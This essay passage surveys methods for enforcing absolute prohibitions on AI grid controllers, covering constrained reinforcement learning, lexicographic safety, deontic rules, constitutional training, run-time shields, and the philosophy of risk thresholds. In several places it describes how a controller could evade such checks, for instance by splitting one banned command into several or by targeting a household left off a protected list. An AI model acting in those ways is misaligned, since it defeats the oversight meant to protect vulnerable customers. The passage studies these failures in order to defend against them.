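If a constraint limits only the total expected harm across all customers, one person can bear all of it. Suppose a utility with 10,000 customers sets a limit of 0.1 expected serious injuries a year. The controller can expose every customer to a risk of 1 in 100,000, or expose one ventilator user to a risk of 1 in 10 and nobody else to any. Both policies use up the limit, so the controller will choose whichever yields more welfare. If cutting the ventilator user's feeder loses the least welfare, that person will bear the risk every time.

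To prevent this, the designer has to give each person a cost function and a limit of their own:

$$J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for every person } i$$

This is the per-person risk cap in the notation of a constrained process. The limit on the total is still needed, because with 10,000 customers and a cap of one in 10,000 each, the caps alone would permit one expected injury a year, ten times the utility's limit.

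Training with a separate limit for each customer is difficult. A city of a million customers needs a million multipliers, and the program has to adjust each one from events that almost never happen to that customer. Ramirez and colleagues cite Lagrangian training with fairness limits for only 100 subgroups. Grouping customers by feeder would reduce the number of multipliers to a manageable level, but one person in a group could again bear the whole burden.

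### Why a limit of zero is difficult

A side constraint permits no violations, so the natural choice is to set the limit $d$ to 0. Most of the theory behind the Lagrangian method excludes that case because it assumes Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy whose violations are strictly below the limit. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the assumption mild because engineers usually know of such a policy, but none exists when $d = 0$, since violations cannot be negative.

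A short derivation shows what goes wrong. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that respects the limit, and let $\hat\pi$ be a policy whose cost is below the limit by a margin $\varphi$. At the correct multiplier $\lambda^*$, no policy has a higher value of $L$ than $\pi^*$ has, so $J(\hat\pi) + \lambda^*\varphi \le J(\pi^*)$. Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)}{\varphi}$$

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives this bound as $1/\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the margin, if rewards are scaled so that the numerator is at most 1. With a limit of 0.01, the margin is at most 0.01 and the bound is at least 100. With a limit of 0.0001, the bound is at least 10,000. With a limit of zero, there is no bound, and the program may keep raising the penalty weight forever.

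Other guarantees also depend on Slater's condition. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) relies on it to prove that solving the problem through multipliers gives the same optimal value as solving it directly. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022), which studies learning from data that another policy collected, shows that no method can ensure zero violations without the condition.

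If the ban covers identifiable commands, a designer can delete them from the controller's set of actions before training. This does not help when a command breaks the rule only in some circumstances. For example, disconnecting a feeder may or may not cut power to someone's ventilator.

### Limits that hold in every situation

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) describes the usual distinction between cumulative constraints and instantaneous ones, which apply at each moment. A cumulative constraint limits an expected total, so it can allow severe harm in winter if there is little in autumn.

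*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) presents a version that falls between the two. After every possible sequence of events, the expected cost from then on must stay within a limit that depends on the current state. Months of good behavior would therefore not allow a controller to exceed that limit later.

A limit that depends on past events requires memory. Suppose a district that lost power last night must not lose it tonight, while a district that kept its power may. Tonight's shortage looks the same in both cases, so a policy based only on the present state must treat them alike and can never cut the district's power. A policy that also uses last night's record can cut it when the rule allows. In Gan and Mandal's version of this example, the policy without memory gets no reward, and the one with memory gets the reward half the time.

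They also prove that finding even a roughly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every problem. They provide a fast algorithm for policies with memory, but the resulting policy may exceed each limit by a small amount that the designer chooses in advance, so this method too does not quite enforce an absolute prohibition.

Zhang and colleagues go further and require a condition to hold at every step. A single multiplier works poorly for this because it gives violations the same weight on a mild evening with spare capacity as on a night when the grid is close to collapse. They report that controllers trained with a single multiplier tend to be too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. Their program trains a second neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state.

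The tests used eight tasks in which simulated robots had to avoid obstacles, stay inside boundaries or keep to a speed limit. Across these tasks, the method achieved the best combination of high reward and few violations, and its training fluctuated less than that of the earlier methods. The network also assigned high penalties where a robot could not brake in time, which could help an engineer see where a rule is hard to keep.

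The experiments' stated rule was that no violation should ever occur, but Zhang and colleagues relaxed it to a tolerance of 0.1 to keep the robots from becoming too cautious. That tolerance would allow roughly a one-in-ten chance of a violation at the next step. Their proof that the method finds the best safe policy assumes that the networks can represent everything exactly and that the problem is convex, which is rarely true of neural-network policies.

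### Ranking safety above everything else

Instead of limiting violations, a designer can rank them. In a lexicographic ordering, the controller compares two policies first by safety and looks at welfare only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive this ordering from an axiom they call "Safety First". Let $o^\dagger$ be the unsafe outcome and let $p$ and $q$ be any two gambles that cannot lead to it. For every probability $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

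$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \;\prec\; q$$

In words, the best safe prospect becomes worse than the worst one as soon as it carries any risk of $o^\dagger$.

No single reward number can represent this preference. If $o^\dagger$ had a finite score, however low, a small enough risk of it would be worth taking for a better result elsewhere, and the axiom forbids that. The controller therefore needs two numbers, one for safety and one for reward. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the best policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties of the best policies for a single reward, while the best policies under an expected-cost limit do not.

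The axiom is too strong for a real grid. Suppose one plan keeps a city supplied with power but has a two-in-a-billion chance of wronging somebody, and another blacks the city out but has a one-in-a-billion chance. Under the axiom, the controller has to choose the blackout. Since two estimated risks will almost always differ at least slightly, welfare would hardly ever affect the decision.

Earlier researchers had already loosened the ordering. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* mentions work by Gábor and colleagues on thresholds, and by Wray and colleagues, who let the controller accept a stated loss in the higher-ranked objective. If all plans with a risk below one in 10,000 count as equally safe, the ordering becomes a risk cap, but the controller still chooses the safest plan available when none meets the cap. An ordinary constrained process has no solution in that case.

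A lexicographic controller can still do what a side constraint forbids. If its first priority is to minimize wrongful cut-offs by anyone, it will wrongly cut off one household to stop a saboteur from doing the same to three. Nozick rejected this kind of minimizing as a "utilitarianism of rights". Counting only the controller's own violations solves the saboteur problem, but the controller would still commit one violation tonight to avoid committing three tomorrow.

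Skalse and colleagues' algorithms provably reach the right ranking, but they do not guarantee safety while the controller is still learning. A utility cannot let a controller discover by experiment which homes have ventilators. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies the ranking to offline learning, in which a controller learns only from recorded data. This avoids dangerous experiments, but the records may contain few evenings like the one the controller will have to handle.

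### Duties written in logic

Some rules are awkward to express as costs, because they concern the order in which things happen. One example is that no district should lose power twice before every other district has lost it once. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, can state such rules directly. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas write the content of a duty as a formula such as

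$$P_{\ge 0.85}\big(\neg\,\text{hazard}\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;\text{goal}\big)$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". A robot satisfies the formula if its probability of reaching the goal without first entering a hazard is at least 0.85.

Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and improves it one state at a time:

1. It calculates the expected reward of the current policy, and the probability of satisfying the formula from each state.
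2. For one state, it calculates what that probability would be if the agent took each available action once and then followed the current policy.
3. It discards the actions for which the probability falls below the required level.
4. Among the rest, it switches to the action with the highest expected reward, if that improves on the current one.
5. It moves to the next state and stops when a full pass changes nothing.

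Makarova and Abbas prove that this process ends in a local optimum, a policy that no single permitted change can improve. Two changes made together might still improve it. Adding random changes lets the program escape a poor local optimum, but Makarova and Abbas concede that waiting for it to find the best policy this way is little better than trying every policy.

Their proof also assumes that testing actions one state at a time keeps the whole policy within the rule, which is not always true. Suppose a controller must have at least a 0.9 probability of getting through a shortage without cutting off any ventilator user. Whatever the controller does, a fault has a 10% chance of cutting somebody off at the start. Otherwise the controller reaches a state from which its present plan always succeeds, so the overall probability is 0.9 and the policy complies. In that state, another plan scores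 better on the controller's objective but succeeds only 90% of the time. This plan passes the test in step 3, so the program adopts it, and the overall probability falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which breaks the rule. To prevent this, the program would have to recalculate the probability from the starting state after every change.

The experiments used two very small problems. In the first, which had four states, the program found the best policy within a few steps. In the second, a robot moved among six locations, and the program got stuck in a local optimum unless it made random changes. With the until-formula above, the program reached the true optimum in 42 of 100 runs at its best setting. A grid with 100 switches, each open or closed, has about $10^{30}$ combinations, so a utility would have to simplify its model drastically to use an algorithm that visits every state.

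*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) puts reasoning about duties in a separate module. In its example, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge, where it may meet people and may see others drowning. The module contains default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. If there is a person on the bridge, the robot has a duty not to push anyone off, and if there is a person in the water, it has a duty to rescue them. The robot enforces the first duty as a constraint on its movements and trains a separate network to carry out the second. When it acts wrongly, a "moral judge" names the reason it overlooked, and the module adds a rule or changes the rules' order of priority.

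In early simulations, the robot learned its duties from this feedback and acted on them, although the judge was a program following fixed rules. An engineer can read the learned rules and correct one without retraining everything else, which is an advantage over a multiplier. But the robot ignores a drowning person until somebody tells it that drowning people matter, so for a grid, this teaching would have to happen in a simulator.

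The order of priority can also change. Dargasz discusses a robot that learns to rank rescue first and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to reach another in the water. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable. A designer who wanted a side constraint would have to fix the prohibition at the top of the order and prevent the judge from moving it.

### Rules in words

A language model that operates a grid could receive the prohibition in plain English, for example "never use one customer's outage to influence other people". This avoids much of the work of defining variables in advance. A model that reads the news might recognize that a plan would make a public example of a household, even if no engineer had anticipated publicity as a factor. However, access to the news would also give the model the means to carry out such a plan.

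It is hard to know how reliably a trained model will follow a written rule. In *Constitutional AI*, a common training method, one model answers a harmful request, a second model criticizes the answer and rewrites it to fit a written constitution, and the designers train the first model on the rewritten answers. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* used this method to compare four constitutions, including a deontological one that prohibits harm intended as a means. The researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 1,000 examples for each constitution, half of them about safety. They also trained versions whose safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

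Models trained on only one kind of harmful request also became safer on other kinds, including some that the researchers had carefully removed from the training data. The models also tended to endorse the moral outlook of their own constitution. But the constitution that worked best on familiar cases was not always the best on unfamiliar ones, so a utility could not choose the wording of its prohibition by testing it only on the shortages its controller was trained on.

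This evidence applies only indirectly to infrastructure controllers. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. The researchers measured its outlook by asking whether it would say things like "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules", but a model can endorse a duty without acting on it. The nine language models in the triage experiment changed their advice when only a patient's race or housing changed, and few hospitals would knowingly permit that.

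Even a high rate of compliance may be too low for a controller. A model that complied in 99.9% of its decisions would break the rule about once a day if it made 1,000 decisions a day. A designer who writes the rule in words must still choose between a penalty and a constraint, because training turns the written rule back into a number. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model trained with a fixed penalty on unsafe answers may still give a few of them if doing so makes it slightly more helpful.

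### Defining targeting in terms the controller can observe

Each of these methods needs some signal that a violation has occurred. A penalty or a cost limit needs a number, a deontic formula needs a label on each state, and a default rule needs a fact that the controller's sensors can establish. A language model needs the relevant facts in the text it receives. A meter supplies the signal for an overloaded line, but no meter measures whether the controller is targeting an individual.

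The swap test is hard to write as a cost because a cost $c(s,a)$ depends on one state and one action, while the test compares what the controller does in one state with what it would do if two people traded places. One evening's log, for example, cannot show whether a household that lost power would also have lost it at another address. To turn the test into a cost, the software would have to construct the swapped state at each step, run the policy on it, and record a violation if the burden moved with the person. Someone would first have to list which variables make up a person's identity and which describe their home. A ban on intended harm is harder still, because it needs a causal model to work out what the controller would have done if the harm were going to happen regardless of its action.

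A simpler definition is easier to evade. Suppose the utility defines targeting as cutting off any household on a list of 200 prominent ones. A controller that has learned to exploit publicity will then get its best permitted score by cutting off the most newsworthy household not on the list.

For this harm, the designer could remove the incentive instead of defining the offence. The software would score every plan on the assumption that other customers will keep using as much electricity as was forecast before anyone lost power. In that score, cutting off one house would do almost nothing to end the shortage, so the controller would have no reason to choose it, whoever lived there. The controller already has the forecast. The drawback is that it could no longer count on people to save power after an honest public appeal, unless the designer added such appeals as a separate action with its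 own effect.

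## Can a run-time filter enforce a prohibition when every action carries risk?

A controller may still propose an action its designers meant to rule out, however carefully they train it. A shield is a separate program that checks each proposed action just before it takes effect and replaces any that break the rule. Engineers first built shields for rules that a system can obey with certainty. Infrastructure controllers can rarely be that certain, which complicates both the mathematics of shields and the idea of an absolute ban.

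### How a classical shield works

To build a classical shield, an engineer needs a model that lists the system's states, the actions available in each state and every state to which each action could lead. The construction works backwards from the harm:

1. Mark every forbidden state as unsafe.
2. Mark any other state as unsafe if every action available there could lead to an unsafe state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
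4. In each state that remains, allow only the actions that cannot lead to an unsafe state.

While the system runs, the shield looks up the current state, lets allowed actions through and replaces any other action with an allowed one.

Suppose a ventilator's battery lasts three hours and a utility needs one hour to restore a feeder it has cut. The forbidden state is an empty battery. If the feeder is off and the battery has one hour left, it will be empty by the time power returns, so step 2 marks that state as unsafe too. With two hours left, reconnecting is safe but waiting another hour is not. If the controller proposes to wait, the shield orders the reconnection instead. A program that checked only whether the next state was forbidden would have intervened an hour too late.

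The guarantee holds because every safe state has at least one allowed action and allowed actions lead only to safe states. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this guarantee holds for any policy. A utility could retrain its controller without rebuilding the shield, and nobody would have to understand the neural network. The shield also never interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule.

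All this holds only if the model is accurate. If the battery is old and lasts 90 minutes, or if nobody has registered the ventilator, the resident may die even though the shield worked as designed. There may also be no safe state to start from. If a shortage forces the utility to cut one of two feeders for five hours, and each serves a ventilator user with a three-hour battery, the shield can't allow either cut.

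### A shield on a simulated grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield in Grid2Op, a power grid simulator used to test control software. At each step the controller could do nothing or disconnect one transmission line. The shield simulated the proposed action one step ahead and predicted each line's load as a fraction of the load at which it overheats. If any line would exceed 0.98, the shield vetoed the action and the controller did nothing.

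In the hardest test, Malik forced a line out of service and measured how many of 200 steps the grid survived, averaged over 20 episodes. In one version of the controller, which was hierarchical, a learned policy chose broad goals for the network's layout and a lower layer checked whether they were feasible.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
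| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time of the ordinary policy but did not enforce its limit, since the average peak load was still 1.14. One likely reason is that a forced outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and doing nothing will not then relieve it. A shield that looks only one step ahead can also detect a danger too late, as with the ventilator's battery. The hierarchical controller did much better, but the shield vetoed its actions only about once in four episodes, and the test did not include an unshielded version for comparison.

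On a much larger grid, the unshielded policy also survived all 200 steps, with a peak load of 0.88 against 0.87 for the full system, so this test provides little evidence about whether the shield was needed. The samples are also small: Malik reports 20 or 30 episodes for most tests but elsewhere gives the number as five. The text still contains an instruction to replace the charts. The study is best read as showing that a shield can run on a simulated grid.

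This shield keeps power lines from overheating. It would not protect the well-known household in the fictional evening shortage, because cutting off one house slightly reduces the load on the lines. Malik's controller cannot switch individual houses, but if a utility connected a similar controller to smart meters, the shield would allow the cut, since a shield enforces only the prohibitions that someone has written into it.

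### An absolute ban meets a small probability

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state, however unlikely. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance, whatever a controller does, that a fault will cut off someone's ventilator, Step 2 marks every state as unsafe. Heck and colleagues' version of the classical shield still works, because it allows the actions with the lowest risk. But like the "Safety First" ordering, it would give up any amount of welfare for a tiny reduction in that risk.

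Moral philosophers who believe in absolute prohibitions face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is plainly permissible even though it carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers three ways an absolutist could respond. The first is to forbid every action that might break the rule, which rules out nearly everything. The second is to forbid only actions that are certain to break it, but almost nothing is certain, so this prohibits almost nothing. The third is to set a threshold, such as forbidding any action with more than a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person.

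If a death is given infinite weight, expected harm cannot be used to rank actions that all carry some risk of death. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. Their chances of causing a deadly reaction are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the three drugs are rated equally bad and the doctor may pick any of them.

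A threshold seems arbitrary, since nobody can easily explain why it should be 0.1% and not 0.2%. A regulator could settle the number by decree. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a harder problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who poses a threat innocently. Let the threshold be 1%, and let each skier have an independent 0.6% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

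$$1 - (1-0.006)^2 \approx 1.2\%$$

so the marksman may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both.

### Replies to the skiers

If the marksman judged each shot separately and ignored the total, the rule would allow killing both skiers with two bullets but forbid killing them with one, because the single shot would carry the whole 1.2% risk. Similarly, a controller whose shield rejected a command to cut two feeders could evade the rule by sending a separate command for each.

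Applying the threshold to the whole sequence of acts would close that loophole but forbid too much. Huemer's example is criminal justice. Suppose courts may run at most a 1% risk of punishing an innocent person, and they convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000. If they convict a million people, they can expect to punish about ten innocent people, so the risk of punishing at least one is close to 100%. The rule would then require abolishing the courts. A utility that makes millions of switching decisions would be in the same position.

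Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, argue that the threshold view survives if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 0.6% chance of being killed while innocent, and because no one faces the combined 1.2%, no one has an objection that the threshold would uphold. This reasoning supports a per-person risk cap, which lets a large system operate even though it will eventually harm someone.

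Huemer objects that such a rule can favour a massacre. A soldier can end a war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Under a threshold of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each resident's risk is exactly 10%. On a grid, a risk cap also needs a separate limit on total deaths, which would prevent this sort of choice. But that limit has to apply to all customers together, so it brings back a milder form of the problem with the courts.

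Huemer prefers to abandon absolute prohibitions. If a violation that is certain to occur has weight $W$, one with probability $p$ has weight $pW$, and enough benefit can outweigh either. This rule is consistent whether it is applied to one act or many, but it turns the side constraint into a penalty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which benefits level off. If the value of saving lives can never exceed 100 units and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000, no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify up to a 10% risk of one. The drawback is that, near the ceiling, saving another thousand people adds almost nothing.

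Martin Smith instead keeps the strict priority but lets people ignore negligible risks, which he defines by how abnormal an event would be rather than how improbable it is. This has some appeal for infrastructure. A ventilator that stops when its battery runs out is behaving normally, even if this happens to very few customers, so a utility presumably could not dismiss the risk of death as negligible. Software would still need a measure of abnormality, which is much harder to obtain than a frequency.

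Sven Ove Hansson suggests that institutions ask whether a risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. A fair rotation of outages might pass this test, but repeatedly cutting off the feeder that is cheapest to disconnect would not.

### Twenty small risks to the same person

The reply by Aboodi and colleagues depends on the risks falling on different people. Suppose a controller takes 20 actions over a winter, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of killing the same ventilator user. Every action is well under a threshold of 1%. Together they carry a risk of

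$$1 - (1-0.004)^{20} \approx 7.7\%$$

Huemer and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy note that the skier problem returns when several risks fall on one person. Huemer grants that the problem may be less troubling there because he expects such cases to be rarer. On a grid, such cases could be common, since a controller may keep choosing the same feeder.

The obvious remedy is for the shield to keep a running total of the risk. Two of these actions carry a combined risk of 0.80% and three carry 1.20%, so the shield would allow two and block the third. The total must not reset each time the person survives, because the next action alone carries only 0.4% and the shield would then allow all 20.

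Someone also has to decide which risks count toward the total. Huemer asks whether a jury should count the risks that other juries have taken. If it does, each conviction makes the next one harder to justify, but if it does not, the standard of proof depends on who is sitting on the jury. Responsibility for harm to a ventilator user could be divided in a similar way if one controller cuts their power and another delays their ambulance. The period matters too, because a limit of 1% a year still permits a risk of about 18% over 20 years.

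Engineers built shields with the same defect. A δ-shield (delta-shield) compares each proposed action with the safest one available and blocks it if it adds too much risk. In one version the permitted addition is a fixed amount, and if that were set at 1%, the shield would allow all 20 actions. Heck and colleagues prove that δ-shields cannot guarantee a limit on the total risk. In their simulated power-management task with a limit of 1%, the controller reached the forbidden state 47.9% of the time both with and without the δ-shield, because the shield never blocked anything.

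*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the defect by making the thresholds for separate steps add up to no more than the overall limit. The system trains a second policy, used as a backup, only for safety. Before each action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on. If the estimate exceeds that step's threshold, the backup policy acts instead.

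For 20 steps and an overall limit of 1%, equal thresholds would be 0.05% each. The shield would block every 0.4% action, including the two that a running total would have allowed. If the system runs indefinitely, the thresholds have to keep shrinking, for example from 0.5% to 0.25% to 0.125%. That series would allow the first 0.4% action and block the others, and after a few years the controller could do hardly anything beyond what its backup policy would have done.

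### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield that keeps a running total of risk can enforce the limit if it counts every risk in full. But it may also block policies that would have respected the limit, because a controller that takes a large risk in one situation may take little risk in another. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with any safe policy.

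Their proof uses a system with five states, which a grid example can illustrate. A ventilator user has no battery, and the evening will bring either a storm or a cold snap, with equal probability. In either case, the controller can cut the user's feeder, which is sure to kill them, or cut another feeder, which harms nobody. The limit on the user's risk of death is 50%, which is far too high for a real utility but keeps the arithmetic simple.

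A controller that would cut the user's feeder only in a storm creates a 50% risk of killing the user and complies with the prohibition, as does one that would cut it only in a cold snap. A controller that would cut it in both cases is certain to kill the user.

Suppose the storm arrives and the controller proposes to cut the user's feeder. The shield cannot observe what the controller would have done in a cold snap. If it blocks the cut, it interferes with the first controller, which was within the limit. If it allows the cut, it must block the same cut in a cold snap, or the third controller will exceed the limit. But then it interferes with the second controller, which was also within the limit. A better program would not help, because the probability depends on events that did not happen, which the shield cannot observe.

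Heck and colleagues offer several weaker shields. The optimistic shield calculates as if the controller would have taken the safest action in every situation that did not arise. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the example it allows the cut in both a storm and a cold snap, so the user is certain to die. The pessimistic shield calculates as if the controller would have taken the most dangerous action in every situation that did not arise. It guarantees that the limit is met but blocks both cuts, and in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

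*Saturated* shields lie between these. They guarantee the limit, and allowing any further policy would break it. In the example, one saturated shield allows the fatal cut only in a storm and another allows it only in a cold snap. Others split the permission, allowing the cut with probability $p$ in a storm and $1-p$ in a cold snap. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of them. If the limit covered deaths in a whole city and the two events endangered different people, the choice of saturated shield would determine who could be put in danger.

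Engineers can build towards a saturated shield by starting with the classical one and adding permissions from a record of what the controller has proposed, checking each time that the worst permitted policy stays within the limit. The order matters because a useless permission granted early can use up the allowance that a useful one needs later. Engineers can also add permissions while the system is in use, but only between episodes. If the shield updated itself in the middle of an evening, it could permit the fatal cut when a storm came, because that permission alone creates a 50% risk. It could permit the cut in a cold snap for the same reason. Each version of the shield would be safe, but the user would die whether a storm or a cold snap came. A grid never stops running, so a utility would have to decide what counts as an episode.

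The following results come from a simulated drone delivery task with a limit of 20%, where the controller ignored safety.

| Shield | Chance of reaching a forbidden state | Proposed choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 24.0% | all |
| Built from records | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built while running | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from records, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

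The shield built from records allowed three times as many choices as the classical one and still met the limit. A version without memory of earlier events lost most of that advantage, except in the power-management task, where it did about as well as the version with memory and sometimes better. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 checks a second, so speed was not an obstacle. However, the largest model had about 87,000 states, and the method requires the engineer to know every probability in the model exactly.

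### When the probabilities are only estimates

No utility knows exactly how likely a ventilator user is to die in a three-hour outage. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields without knowing the exact probabilities. They try each action many times in a simulator and calculate, for each possible result, a range that probably contains its true probability. They then build the shield using the worst combination of probabilities within those ranges.

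The experiments compared these robust shields with ones built from a single best estimate of each probability, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. The tasks were media streaming, a grid of coloured squares with bombs, and the game Pac-Man. The robust shields met the required level of safety, while the others often fell short when samples were few. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence for robust shields than these tests are. It guarantees the required level of safety whenever all the true probabilities lie within their ranges, and the experiments set the ranges so that this would hold with 95% confidence.

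With too few samples, the ranges were so wide that no shield could guarantee the required safety. This would be a serious obstacle to enforcing a cap of one in 10,000. If a utility simulated 20,000 outages and nobody died, the usual 95% range for the risk of death would still reach up to about 1.8 in 10,000. The utility would need about 37,000 simulated outages without a death to bring the top of the range below the cap, and more if many such ranges had to be right at once. The simulator would also have to model how ventilator users die accurately, which a utility cannot check by experiment.

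Goodall and Belardinelli offer three versions of their shield. Only the version for known dynamics guarantees safety from the start of training. The version for estimated dynamics gives a statistical guarantee, and the one for entirely unknown dynamics depends on danger estimates that become reliable only as the system learns.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, in their model, every safe policy can pass the shield. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because their controller has to give the shield more information. The shield stores a *violation budget*, which is how much probability of breaking the rule is still allowed. With each action, the controller must specify the budget it will have in each situation that could follow, and the average of these must not exceed the current budget.

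In the storm example, the controller starts with a budget of 50%. Before the weather turns, it can declare 100% for a storm and 0% for a cold snap, or the reverse, because either averages 50%, but it cannot declare 100% for both. Because the controller declares these values in advance, the shield no longer has to infer what it would have done in the other case. But designers must build a controller that makes these declarations, so a utility could not simply attach the shield to one it already owned.

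### A banned command or a budget for each person

A utility could use a shield to ban a class of commands or to limit the risk to each person. For example, it could forbid the controller from cutting off fewer than 100 homes at a time during a shortage, except where a household has agreed or its turn has come in a published rota. The shield can check this from the command, the rota and a list of agreements, without estimating a probability or tracking past outages. A ban with no tolerance for violations is practical here because most commands have no chance of breaking it.

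Huemer discusses a similar escape, in which the absolute prohibition covers only intended harm and people can be sure of obeying it because they know their own intentions. He doubts this works, because people may be mistaken about their intentions, and because a ban on intentionally harming the innocent still leaves open how sure one must be that someone is not innocent. A shield that banned intended harm would also depend on probabilities again, since the tests for intention rely on a causal model that may be wrong. Banning commands avoids that problem, but a controller could evade the ban by targeting 99 neighbours along with the household it was exploiting. Having to do so would at least reduce the benefit of the manoeuvre and make it easier to notice.

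A risk budget covers harm from any cause, including side effects. It requires a record of each person's accumulated risk that is kept through software updates and changes of supplier, and an estimate of how much risk each outage adds. If a record is missing, it is safest to assume the person has no budget left. But a database failure would then leave the controller with no permitted action in a shortage, so the shield needs a fallback, such as exceeding people's budgets by as little as possible and alerting an operator.

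In the evening shortage, a shield could block both harmful cuts without a record of past outages, because each cut breaks a rule by itself. It would need a record in the case of someone with a four-hour battery whose feeder is switched off for three hours every week. Each outage looks safe enough by itself, and only the record shows how often the controller has relied on that battery.

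## How can a prohibition be checked before and after deployment?

Before installing a controller, a utility can calculate how likely its whole policy is to break a rule over weeks or months. While the controller is running, a shield checks each command. Once the controller is in use, an auditor can compare what it did with what the rules allowed.

### Calculating the risk of a finished policy

The main technique is probabilistic model checking. A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open in every state. Once training has fixed the policy $\pi$, no choices remain, and the model becomes a Markov chain, a list of states with a probability for each move between them. Let $p_k(s)$ be the chance of reaching a forbidden state within $k$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is itself forbidden. Otherwise $p_0(s) = 0$, and

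$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\; p_{k-1}(s')$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shortage evening follows a quiet one. On a shortage evening, the controller's policy has a 2% chance of leaving a ventilator user without power by the next evening, and otherwise a quiet evening follows. Starting from a quiet evening, the risk of this harm is zero after one step, 0.1 × 2% = 0.2% after two, and 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38% after three. A model checker calculates these figures directly, whereas a simulation would only estimate them and could run for a very long time without producing a rare accident.

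Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use model checking to check whether an agent has the duties its designers wanted. In their example, a drone carries hazardous biological material to a hospital. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so it takes the shortest route, which passes over a children's playground. Wind blows it off course on 30% of its moves, so no route is perfectly safe. The designers want it to have at least a 75% chance of avoiding the playground.

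To check a rule, the program first finds the policy with the highest expected reward and deletes every action that policy would not take. It then passes the remaining Markov chain to Storm, a model checker, which calculates whether the rule holds. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, the reported checks took 21 to 25 seconds each on an old laptop processor.

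This work uses "ought" in an unusual sense, in which an agent ought to bring about whatever its reward-maximizing policy guarantees. By this definition, the controller in the evening shortage ought to cut off the well-known household, because doing so loses only 50 units. The check can therefore show that a reward function leads to the wrong conduct, but the prohibition must come from another source.

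When a policy fails, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas repair it without changing the reward. Their most successful method adjusts the policy in small steps. Each step raises the chance of avoiding the playground while that chance is below 75%, and raises the expected reward once the chance is above 75%. The drone's expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120 with this method, and to about 110 with the other repair methods they tried.

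The program also checks what an agent will do after it has broken a rule. It forces the violation in the model and tests the policy from there. Without this test, a policy that behaves well until its first mistake and badly afterward could pass. A utility could use the test to check that, after wrongly cutting off a ventilator user, a controller reconnects that user's feeder before any other.

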